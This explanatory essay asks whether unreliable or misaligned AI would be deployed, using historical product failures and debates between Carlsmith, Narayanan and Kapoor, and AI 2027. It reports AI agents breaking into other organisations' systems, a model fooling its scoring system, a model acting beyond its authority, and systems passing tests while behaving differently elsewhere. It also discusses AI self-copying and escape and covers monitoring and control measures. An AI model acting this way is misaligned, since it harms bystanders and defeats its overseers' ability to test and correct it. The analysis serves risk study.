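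The law seems to have worked mainly as a threat. Neither company's account of its pauses mentions an order from a regulator. OpenAI justified its restrictions on Astra under its own Preparedness Framework, which it can rewrite. But breaking into computers is a crime in many countries, Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, and members of Congress were demanding answers. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, many other AI companies were worried enough about new rules to sign a letter urging the U.S. government not to ban models that anyone can download. In Australia, OpenAI promised to set up a group of independent local experts to recommend better ways of reporting incidents by the end of the year.

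Publicity probably mattered more than sales or the law in July. OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face had announced the attack, and Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI came forward. Before that, OpenAI had failed to act on warning signs, and Anthropic had not noticed a break-in from April. OpenAI was also raising money from investors at a valuation of over $1 trillion, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

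The developers' own concern was also genuine. In February, Anthropic undid three days of training after it saw signs that a model was learning to fool its scoring system. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new features. None of the 2026 break-ins was public then, so embarrassment can't explain these steps. Anthropic also had commercial reasons, since a model that cheats in training is likely to be a worse product and a stolen model is a huge loss. These details come from Anthropic itself, which had a strong incentive in August to show that it had been careful.

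That concern did not prevent the break-ins. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not led it to expect such severe misalignment. Customers could not have prevented the damage by refusing to buy, because the models did it before or apart from any sale. Some models may never be sold. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Buyers have no influence over how a company tests or uses such a model.

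Anthropic does not seem to think the market will slow developers down enough. In its August post, it warned of a race to the bottom and called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the whole industry to coordinate its pace as soon as possible. A leading company might want such a mechanism partly to hold back its rivals. But if customers reliably refused models from developers who cut corners on safety, a careful company would have much less need for one.

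## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The Xbox 360 stayed popular although about a quarter of the consoles broke within two years, while California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways after an incident that, according to Waymo, injured nobody. The failure rate alone can't explain which products people tolerate, so the table below compares the cases by features that might. It lists the worst kind of failure that happened in each case, except for GPT-6.1 Astra, where it lists the kind that OpenAI wanted to prevent.

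| Case | Benefit to the user | Worst single failure | Visible? | Recoverable? | Repairable after sale? | Who bears the harm | Who could stop it | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early cars: breakdowns | Travel at any time | Ruined trip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Owner | Buyers | Buyers accepted them |
| Early cars: deaths | Travel at any time | Fatal crash | Yes | No | Rarely | In cities, mostly pedestrians | Cities, courts, Congress | Buyers accepted them; many others objected |
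| Airlines before 1941 | Speed | Death of all on board | Yes | No | Partly | Passengers, crew | Passengers, government | Most people stayed away |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Fast travel | 189 deaths | Not before a crash | No | Yes | Passengers, crew | Regulators, airlines | Regulators grounded it after a second crash |
| Unix and C | Speed on cheap computers | Worm or break-in | Often not | Often | Yes | Users, other people online | Programmers | Users accepted them for decades |
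| Windows and CrowdStrike | Useful programs, security | 8.5 million crashed computers | Crashes yes, security flaws no | Mostly | Yes | Customers, their customers | Makers, large customers | Most customers stayed |
| Pentium | Fast calculation | Unnoticed wrong result | No | Depends on use | Only with a new chip | Owner | Intel, computer makers | Outcry, but few returns |
| Xbox 360 | Games | Dead console | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a high cost | Owner, later Microsoft | Buyers, Microsoft | Buyers accepted it |
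| Driverless cars | A ride | Pedestrian's death | Yes | No | Yes | Riders, bystanders | Regulators | Riders accepted them; officials restricted them |
| Tesla's supervised driving | Easier driving | Fatal crash | To an alert driver | Only before a crash | Yes | Driver, bystanders | Drivers, regulators | Use grew |
| Chat assistants | Quick answers | Lost court case | Often not | Usually | Yes | User, sometimes others | Users, developers | Users accepted them |
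| Coding agents | Less programming | Deleted database | Often, with tests | Usually | Yes | Firm, sometimes its customers | Firms | Firms accepted them |
| AI agents in tests, 2026 | Research for the developer | Break-in elsewhere | Not for days or months | Partly | Not on sale | Bystanders | Developers | Developers paused some work |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Long tasks without help | Acting beyond its authority | Not always | Not always | Yes | Mainly customers | OpenAI | OpenAI withheld it |

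Tolerance is most closely associated with recoverable failures. Customers stayed with the Xbox, Windows, chat assistants and coding agents, whose usual failures wasted time or money they could spare. However, a recoverable failure can still be too expensive. Worn-out batteries hurt nobody, but they helped put the early electric taxi companies out of business.

When failures were deadly, buyers' behavior depended partly on who died. Most Americans stayed off airliners while crashes were common, although high fares also kept them away. During the same years they bought cars in enormous numbers, and in cities most of the people those cars killed were pedestrians.

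Being able to repair a product after sale affected sellers more than buyers. It let Microsoft sell Windows 2000 with known defects and Waymo keep its service running through several recalls. It helps customers less when they have to install the repair themselves or the repair doesn't work.

Most of the outright refusals came from officials and companies. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX and took Cruise's taxis off the road, IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, and OpenAI withheld its model. Customers were still buying when most of these decisions came. Customers refused more slowly and less visibly, for example by taking the train instead of flying.

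These patterns are only suggestive. The table has 14 rows, but seven features would allow 128 combinations even if each had just two values. The features also tend to occur together. Software faults, for example, are usually both recoverable and easy to patch, so it is hard to tell which of these made customers patient.

### The cases that fit badly

The Pentium is the oddest case. Its division error was rare and did little known harm, yet it caused an uproar, while more than a billion people use chat assistants that give wrong answers far more often. Both kinds of error are hard to notice. The most likely explanation is that people expected a processor to divide correctly every time, and nobody had led them to expect that of a chatbot. Few consumers replaced their chips, however, so the evidence that the market refused the Pentium comes mainly from newspaper coverage.

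The 737 MAX had every feature that should make customers refuse a technology, since its failure was deadly and irreversible. Passengers still kept boarding for more than four months after the first crash because they trusted the plane's certification.

Tesla's supervised driving can also kill its buyer, but its users can take over the car at any moment, which may make them feel safer than they are. Airline passengers and pedestrians have no such control.

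### Function before reliability

The table also leaves out how buyers' priorities can change as a product matures. Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business professor, argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that buyers often choose at first by what a product can do, later by its reliability, then by convenience and finally by price. According to a study guide by SuperSummary, each stage begins once products offer more than buyers need at the stage before. Disk drive makers, for example, competed on reliability only after they had met the demand for capacity and small size.

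Christensen's order follows from the adoption rule if failures do little harm. When only one product can do a job, u, the value of the next best option, is low, and buyers accept many failures. As rivals catch up, u rises, and so does the success rate that buyers require. But when failures do great harm, as with the cleaning robot that ruins sofas, a better alternative barely changes the required success rate. So the order should hold much better for word processors and chat assistants than for planes, which have to be reliable before most people will consider them.

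The history of C fits the order well. Programmers chose C for its speed and put up with its memory-safety flaws. Google began moving to Rust when it could get memory safety at about the same speed.

However, buyers sometimes accept more danger to get a cheaper, more reliable product. Harvard Magazine's *Clayton Christensen on disruptive innovation* (2014) describes how Toyota, Honda and Nissan won American customers with cars that were less safe and less comfortable than Detroit's, but cheaper and less likely to need repairs.

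The order is hard to use for prediction because nobody knows beforehand when buyers will decide that a product does enough. Gabriel's condition that software be "basically good" has the same weakness. Christensen misjudged the timing at least once. Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* recalls that in January 2006 he doubted Apple could keep up the success of its music player, the iPod. He thought a company that makes all the parts fit together has the advantage only until products are functional and reliable enough. iPod sales kept growing until 2008. Still, his wider theory of how cheap newcomers overtake leading firms became so popular that people rarely question its predictions, according to commentators cited in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*

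### Starr's attempt to measure acceptable risk

All of these comparisons infer what people will tolerate from their past behavior, a method economists call revealed preference. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used it in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* to look for general laws of acceptable risk. He assumed that society had learned through trial, error and correction to strike an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it caused. If so, the balance could be found in accident records, and governments could use it to judge new technologies.

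Starr estimated the annual benefit per person and the risk of death for a range of activities, and concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. He also concluded that the risk they accept rises with about the third power of the benefit, so they will accept about eight times the risk from an activity that is twice as beneficial, and that they seem to judge how much other risk is acceptable by comparing it with the death rate from disease.

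The first conclusion would explain much of the table. It suggests why people who enjoyed driving a dangerous car might object to another driver's car on their children's street. But Starr's categories don't fit the cases neatly, because he classed motor vehicles and commercial aviation as involuntary.

Starr's numbers did not hold up when Otway and Cohen (1975) repeated his analysis with the same data in *Revealed Preferences*. They found that acceptable risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones, so doubling the benefit would multiply the acceptable risk by 3.5 and 64 respectively. The two fitted curves also crossed, so the gap between voluntary and involuntary risk had no fixed size. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural disasters, at an arbitrary level of benefit.

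Part of Starr's evidence for the third-power law came from miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their wages. Otway and Cohen objected that most of a miner's wage pays for his labor, and he would earn that part in a safe job too. When they subtracted $2 an hour for ordinary work, the risk rose roughly in proportion to the remaining pay.

The estimates of benefit were just as fragile. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much income people would lose without it. Otway and Cohen showed that the industry's total sales would put the figure at about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as the entire gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risk.

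Otway and Cohen also doubted that falling risk explained why more people took up driving and flying. While the share of Americans traveling by car grew about sevenfold, disposable income grew about fourfold after inflation, so more people may have driven because they could afford cars. The airline figures from the 1930s have the same problem, since fares fell as safety improved.

Starr was more careful than many people who cited him. In a letter he called the article a "tentative attempt" (Starr), and Otway and Cohen credited him with stating its limits properly. They agreed that people accept more risk when they can control or avoid it, but rejected the idea that a simple formula could describe how much more.

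Another problem is that a society may take a very long time to correct its errors. An estimate of acceptable risk based on American road deaths per vehicle would be about thirty times higher for 1907 than for 2024. Neither level is necessarily the balance people wanted, and federal safety standards for cars arrived only in the 1960s.

### Asking people what they accept

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues tested Starr's approach by asking people directly. They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and how far each risk was from an acceptable level.

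If society had already balanced risks against benefits, the riskier activities should have seemed more beneficial. The researchers found little systematic relationship between current risk and perceived benefit, and respondents generally considered the current risks too high. But the level of risk that respondents would accept did rise with benefit. So Starr was probably right that people will accept more danger for a greater benefit, but wrong to assume that existing dangers show how much they will accept.

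The respondents also rated each risk on nine characteristics, such as whether people took it voluntarily, whether they could control it, and how new it was. These ratings mostly reflected two dimensions. One was roughly how new, involuntary and poorly understood a risk was, and the other was how likely an accident was to be fatal. The two dimensions helped predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. This may partly explain why a robotaxi faces stricter demands than a human driver who is more dangerous on average.

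Fischhoff and Slovic's main objection, that people often put up with a risk without finding it acceptable, applies to these cases. People may have no better option, or no power to change the product. The pedestrians of the 1920s learned to live with cars after losing the argument over the streets. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, many people regularly used AI systems they were unwilling to trust.

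Surveys have the opposite weakness, because a respondent can ask for more safety without giving anything up for it. Cincinnati showed how much this matters, since far fewer people voted for speed governors than had signed the petitions for them. The survey was also small, and members of a civic group may worry more about public dangers than other people do. The level of safety people really accept is probably between the level they tolerate and the level they ask for.

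### The products that nobody remembers

Forgotten failures can make buyers seem much more tolerant of unreliable products than they were. Suppose, as an invented example, that buyers reject 80 of 100 unreliable products and accept 20. If historians remember half of the accepted products but only one in 20 of the rejected ones, they will know of ten successes and four failures. Buyers will appear to have accepted 71% of unreliable products when they accepted only 20%. Products that makers abandoned during testing, like Garfinkel's cleaning robot, are even harder to count.

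Passenger airships are one of the few rejected technologies that people remember. By the middle of 1914, a German airship line had carried more than 10,000 paying passengers, and in the 1930s many people expected airships to be the future of long-distance flight. On May 6, 1937, the *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey, killing 35 of the 97 people on board and one person on the ground. Its sister ship never carried a paying passenger, and the Germans scrapped it in 1940. The airship's decline is the best historical support for Russell's prediction that one vivid incident can end an industry. More people died on American airlines in 1936 than in the *Hindenburg* fire, yet the airlines' business grew. But other factors also contributed to the airship's disappearance. The United States would not export helium, so the sister ship had to use hydrogen, which burns, and by 1939 airplanes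 were carrying passengers across the Atlantic much faster.

### Two ways of getting used to failure

Customers who live with a faulty product often come to expect less of it. Unix users learned to do without features, and companies that had suffered years of Windows crashes waited for the first service pack before installing Windows 2000. Such customers are usually right to lower their estimate of how often the product works. They protect themselves against failures and keep the product because it is still worth having. If a more reliable rival appears, they can raise their expectations again.

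An organization can get used to a known fault in a more dangerous way, by coming to believe it is safe because it has not yet caused disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Her example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven.

The fault was in the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between the sections of the booster rockets. Vaughan expected to find that managers at NASA, the American space agency, had knowingly broken the rules, but according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the records showed them consistently following an established procedure. Engineers could examine the seals only after a shuttle returned. When they found a problem, they worked out the cause and tried to fix it, for example with heat-resistant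 putty. Because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to regard the remaining risk as acceptable. It was 36°F on the day of the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, but they lacked the data to persuade NASA, and their own managers overruled them.

The shuttle program's 24 safe returns before the *Challenger* disaster were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. Even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would have been a 38% chance of 24 safe returns in a row. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* says NASA's staff were overconfident partly because they had never experienced a death in flight. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing. The investigators, including Vaughan, reached conclusions much like those about *Challenger*.

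People can decide to live with a fault without normalizing it. When the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash, its staff still regarded the fault as dangerous but misjudged how much time they had to fix it.

The coding company that He and colleagues studied is harder to classify. As agents wrote more code, people there reviewed a smaller share of changes, and the usual measures of quality did not get worse. This could be the early stage of normalization of deviance or a sensible decision to stop doing unnecessary checks. More months without an accident would not show which it is, because the most damaging flaws are rare and may stay hidden for years. To find out, the company would have to search for such flaws in the code that nobody had read.

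## What the precedents show about the claim

People who predict that unreliable AI would not be deployed could mean any of four things, and the evidence from cars, consoles and chat assistants does not affect all four in the same way.

| What nobody will deploy | Verdict | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreliable AI of any kind | False | More than a billion people use chat assistants that make mistakes |
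| Obviously useless AI | True, with few exceptions | Robots for most household tasks are still not in commercial use |
| AI known to risk severe, irreversible harm | False as a general rule, untested for the worst harms | The FAA let the 737 MAX fly after one crash, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over milder faults |
| AI whose dangerous failures are too rare to appear in testing | False | Buyers can't refuse a product because of a fault that nobody has found |

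### Useless AI, and useful AI with the wrong aims

The success of ChatGPT disproved the broadest version of the claim, that nobody would deploy unreliable AI at all. Carlsmith accepts a much narrower version, that nobody will deliberately deploy AI that is obviously not useful. He expects even careless developers to test a system extensively before release. They would notice if it couldn't follow instructions sensibly or kept trying to cheat its own scoring system.

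Testing also catches some systems with the wrong aims, because such systems often do their jobs badly. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the example of a program that learned to classify a skin tumor as malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. The program will do badly on more varied photographs, so a hospital that tests it properly will reject it.

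But a system can be designed to do the wrong thing and still seem to work. Hadshar also describes a healthcare screening system from 2019 that estimated how sick patients were by predicting the cost of their care. Care for Black patients cost less because they had worse access to it, so the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. It did what its designers had specified, and a test of its cost predictions might have found nothing wrong.

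Hadshar concludes that a wrong aim can do large-scale harm only if it is subtle enough for someone to deploy the system where the stakes are high, and then leads to behavior very different from what the designers wanted. Carlsmith fears this combination. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are much cleverer than people and will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. The chimps don't care about helping anyone and would seize power if they had a good chance, but they behave well in the laboratory. He thinks a pandemic would put people under strong pressure to use the chimps despite the risk, and that anyone who refused would fall behind rivals who didn't.

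The analogy depends on the chimps being far more capable than any safe alternative, which makes u, the value of the next best option in the adoption rule, low. If ordinary scientists could design the vaccine only a week later than the chimps, it would be much easier to resist using the chimps.

### AI that people know to be dangerous

The claim that people refuse products they know could do severe, irreversible harm is false as a general rule. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash, although it expected more crashes if the plane was not repaired, and motorists kept buying cars they knew could kill.

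Carlsmith gives several reasons why an AI developer might also go ahead despite knowing the danger. Most of the harm might fall on other people. Any single release might add only a little to the total danger, even if many releases together add a lot. A rival might be about to release something similar. Developers may also accept a risk to their own lives, as many people have done for power, glory or scientific discovery.

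The number of developers matters too. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers could each release a dangerous system and that each independently has a 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all ten hold back is about 35%. Even if each had a 99% chance, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one went ahead. That developer would probably be the one that most underestimated the danger, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the prize is worth. Real developers do not decide independently, because they read the same research and face some of the same laws.

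Carlsmith thinks competition need not lead to recklessness. Drug companies also gain by being first, but he sees no race to the bottom on drug safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability have raised the minimum standard. He thinks whether the same will happen with AI is an empirical question that can't be settled with abstract models of competition.

### Tolerating bugs and tolerating catastrophe

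None of the precedents involved a product that its makers believed might kill most of humanity, so the precedents can't show that people would tolerate one. Most of the failures customers accepted were recoverable. For example, people who kept using a word processor that crashed showed only that they would accept losing an hour's work.

The deaths that people tolerated came a few at a time. American roads killed about 140 people a day in 1966, but Americans probably would not have tolerated a daily airliner crash that killed as many. Nuclear power is a better guide than cars to how people treat a technology they associate with disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants. A plant's accidents mostly affected the area around it, and public backlash is generally thought to have severely limited the industry in many countries.

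On this evidence, people are likely to be much stricter about catastrophes than about bugs, but not necessarily strict enough. Carlsmith notes that a bridge doesn't have to survive a nuclear attack, but a building that stores a virus capable of killing nearly everyone should. But he finds the safety record of high-security laboratories, nuclear plants and nuclear weapons sites "very far from comforting". Strictness also depends on people recognizing the danger before they deploy the product.

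### Failures too rare to appear in testing

Suppose that an AI agent fails dangerously once in every million tasks, at random, and that its developer tests it on 100,000 tasks. The chance that the developer sees no dangerous failure at all is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 90%

If an agent fails dangerously once in a million tasks and customers give it a billion tasks a day, it will fail dangerously about 1,000 times a day. A developer who tested it on 100,000 tasks would not have been careless by ordinary standards, since that is a large test.

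A bigger test helps, but slowly. The third column below shows the highest failure rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a test with no failures. The last column shows how many failures that rate would produce each day at a billion tasks a day.

| Tasks tested | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is 1 in a million | Highest plausible rate after a clean test | Failures a day at that rate |
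| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1 in 3,300 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 1 in 33,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 37% | 1 in 330,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 5% | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 1 in 3.3 million | 300 |

To be 95% confident of less than one dangerous failure a day, the developer would need about three billion clean tests in a row. That is as many tasks as customers would give the agent in three days.

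A product that fails once in a million uses can still be worth releasing. If each success is worth $1 and nobody checks the work, then under the adoption rule the agent is worth using as long as a failure costs less than about $1 million. Very few failures of a chat assistant cost close to that much. But the developer doesn't know the failure rate, and it can't estimate L, the loss from a failure, for a kind of failure it has never seen.

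Companies have many times released products with rare faults that nobody knew about, as Intel did with the Pentium. Customers can't refuse a product because of a fault that nobody has found. They could refuse every powerful AI system because it might have such a fault, but they show no sign of doing so.

At least one developer admits that testing has this limit. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan (2026) writes that some failures inevitably appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. To find them afterward, reasoning models check users' responses for signs that the model misbehaved. This is similar to the crash reports that Windows XP sent to Microsoft, and it suits failures that do little harm the first time but doesn't help with those that can't be undone.

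A long run without failures can also make people careless. A passage on the programmer Simon Willison's website warns that organizations skip human oversight because "it worked last time" and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. NASA's staff similarly took the shuttle's 24 safe returns as evidence that it was safe.

### Why misaligned AI may be different

The calculation above assumes that failures are random and that the tests resemble real use. Both assumptions suit ordinary faults better than misalignment. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, similarly distinguishes ordinary errors, such as hallucinations, from more worrying cases in which a model acts strategically. Almost all of the precedents from before 2026 involve ordinary faults.

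Carlsmith describes three ways highly capable, misaligned AI would differ from most earlier technology. Each makes it harder to fix problems after release but also gives developers a reason to be more careful beforehand.

Developers train an AI model until it does well on some measure, and often can't explain how it does so. Engineers, by contrast, can predict how a bridge or plane will behave because they know the physics and design each part accordingly. A patch to an AI model is therefore less trustworthy. Intel could restore the missing entries in the Pentium's table and know that it had fixed the fault, but a developer who trains a model not to lie may instead have taught it not to tell lies that people would detect. Buyers do have a reason to keep a system they don't understand away from important decisions, and Narayanan and Kapoor say many organizations do this. But Carlsmith points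 out that a model can succeed commercially without anyone understanding it. He also admits that nobody has worked out how much of earlier technologies' safety came from theory and how much from trial and error.

The system may try to pass its tests. Carlsmith retells an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. After each mutation, his program measured the new organism's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop reproducing until it was over. Ofria then randomized the test's inputs to make them harder to recognize, and the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some of them passed the test.

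These organisms had no intentions, so an AI system does not need to scheme for tests to select for behavior that merely passes them. If an agent behaves well whenever it might be in a test, the table above is far too optimistic, because even ten billion clean tests would not show how it acts elsewhere. Developers who know this can discount good results and give a new system less access to the outside world, but those under pressure to release may prefer to believe the results.

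The system's errors may also spread. A crashed plane does not make other planes crash, but an AI system that gets onto other computers might copy itself. If the number of copies doubled every hour, there would be 4,096 after 12 hours and almost 17 million after 24. A patch would then be useless, because the developer would no longer control the machines that needed it. The worms of the early 2000s showed how far a program can spread before people install a patch, though they could not adapt when someone tried to remove them. A real escape would probably spread more slowly than hourly doubling, since capable models need a lot of computing power. Carlsmith himself expects that AI systems that seek power would often fail to get it.

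The possibility that a system could spread also gives its builders their strongest reason for caution, because they might be among its victims. Carlsmith says that everyone involved in making a doomsday virus has a strong incentive not to let it out. But that incentive only affects people who believe they have made something that dangerous. Spreading undermines patching regardless of what anyone believes, so overall the differences make the precedents less reassuring.

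### Whether misaligned AI would seek power

Much of the danger in Carlsmith's argument comes from misaligned systems seeking power, which some philosophers doubt they would do. The usual reason to expect power-seeking is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same means, such as money, resources and their own survival. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defenses of the thesis establishes a version strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe.

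If Thorstad is right, a misaligned AI may be more like other faulty products than Carlsmith fears, and the precedents may apply to it better. That would not be enough to support the prediction that rare failures will keep dangerous AI off the market, because a system can do severe damage without wanting power. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed to be pursuing a narrow task.

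Thorstad was also one of the outside reviewers of Carlsmith's report. Another, the philosopher Christian Tarsney, was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith about avoiding disasters after deployment. Assuming the earlier steps of the argument held, Tarsney estimated a 40% chance that deployed systems would seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. His estimate for the whole argument was 3.5%.

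### Whether early failures would be a warning

Garfinkel argued in 2020 that if AI improves gradually, early, small failures may frighten people. He expected people to notice the problem well before it became catastrophic, and hoped that they would not then "plough ahead creating systems that keep failing in this horrible, confusing way."

Carlsmith agrees that such warnings would be valuable, and would rather have them early, but he doubts that they would be enough, because people can notice a problem without solving it. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which misbehavior people will catch, so the warnings might stop while the problem remained. And some developers would go ahead anyway. He compares the situation to climate change, which scientists largely agreed on in the 1980s and governments still have not solved.

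The incidents of 2026 were warnings of this kind, and the response supports both men. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work, but mostly for a few weeks. In July, Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment until it had built new safeguards. But he also wrote, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, that "we have become numb to all this", and that people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when the misalignment interferes with a planned deployment. If he is right, the AI industry is beginning to normalize deviance.

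### Regulation and partial control

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor look to regulation as well as customers to keep dangerous AI off the market. They expect regulation to end races to cut safety, as it did in mining and meatpacking, by making companies pay for their accidents. A government can do this by setting standards and inspecting companies, making them liable for harm, or requiring labels and certificates that show buyers how safe a product is. The journalist Thompson summarizes their view of history as an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up.

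The precedents support the claim about the general pattern but not about the speed. Federal safety standards for cars came decades late, but Congress could still act. If an AI catastrophe were irreversible, a law passed afterward would be too late.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control an AI system without making its aims match their own. Auditors can test it before and during use, monitors can watch for unexpected behavior, and a fail-safe can return it to a safe state when something goes wrong. Operators can give it access only to the data and tools it needs, and make its actions reversible where possible. Regulators took a similar approach to stock markets after the Flash Crash of 2010, when they introduced new limits such as circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading.

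These measures reduce L, much as version control does for coding agents. They also address part of Carlsmith's case, because a system that can't reach anything important can't do much harm, whatever its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the risk that a system will deceive its testers as an engineering problem. Testers can examine the system's internals, use other AI systems to help, and keep further defenses in place in case the tests fail.

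Their optimism has stated exceptions:

- They leave military AI out of their analysis.
- The competitive benefits of AI might be so great that companies race to cut safety despite the usual checks.
- A company might be so large that its accident did catastrophic damage before it could go out of business. They imagine a faulty agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data everywhere.
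- An agent might escape from an obscure company and copy itself. They discuss this as a form of misalignment, which they consider speculative, and would defend against it partly through better cybersecurity.
- In some industries, such as social media, it is hard to trace harm to a product, so neither the market nor regulators respond well.
- People might adopt AI too quickly for regulators to keep up. In 2025 they had seen no example of this in tasks with serious consequences.

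These exceptions cover much of what worries Carlsmith, so the two sides disagree mainly about how likely the exceptions are. The 2026 break-ins were a mild version of an agent escaping, and they started at leading developers rather than obscure ones. Tesla's supervised driving kept gaining users while federal investigators studied it, which is close to a case of adoption moving faster than regulators.

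### The exchange with the authors of AI 2027

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The reply argues that the most aggressive users, rather than the most careful, will determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals were slow to adopt formal prediction tools, but the paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions. Its other example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. After an update in 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, and people went on asking it factual questions once it was back.

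The Grok episode is good evidence against Russell's idea that one vivid incident would drive customers away. The figure for doctors is weaker evidence than it looks, because doctors who ask ChatGPT whether they have missed anything still make the decision themselves, which Narayanan and Kapoor could count as a controlled use.

AI Futures Project also considers the AI companies themselves, governments and armed forces to be the most important users. If that is right, precedents about shoppers matter less, because a developer that uses its own model for research does not have to sell it to anyone.

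The two groups also disagree about whether catastrophic misalignment is too speculative to guide policy. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true danger might be zero and further research could settle the matter. AI Futures Project replies that nobody has an objective probability of nuclear war either, and that in early 2020 some people dismissed COVID-19 as a speculative risk. One well-chosen example proves little, as AI Futures Project partly acknowledges, but the group is right that being unsure how large L is does not justify setting it at zero.

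In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that, on the current path, AI systems will continue to be misaligned, "often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations." They also agreed that a system that does well on average can still behave far worse in the worst case than any person would. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept that developers will release systems with dangerous faults that testing has missed. But they expect outside controls to keep helping, while *AI 2027* expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why a middle ground between the two views is so hard to find.

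For now, however, the two groups recommend the same policy. According to Asterisk, they want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and never to give one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They also say current systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as data centers. If everyone followed this advice, undetected faults would do limited harm. But customers have often paid for more autonomy, buying cars that need less supervision and coding agents whose work nobody reads.
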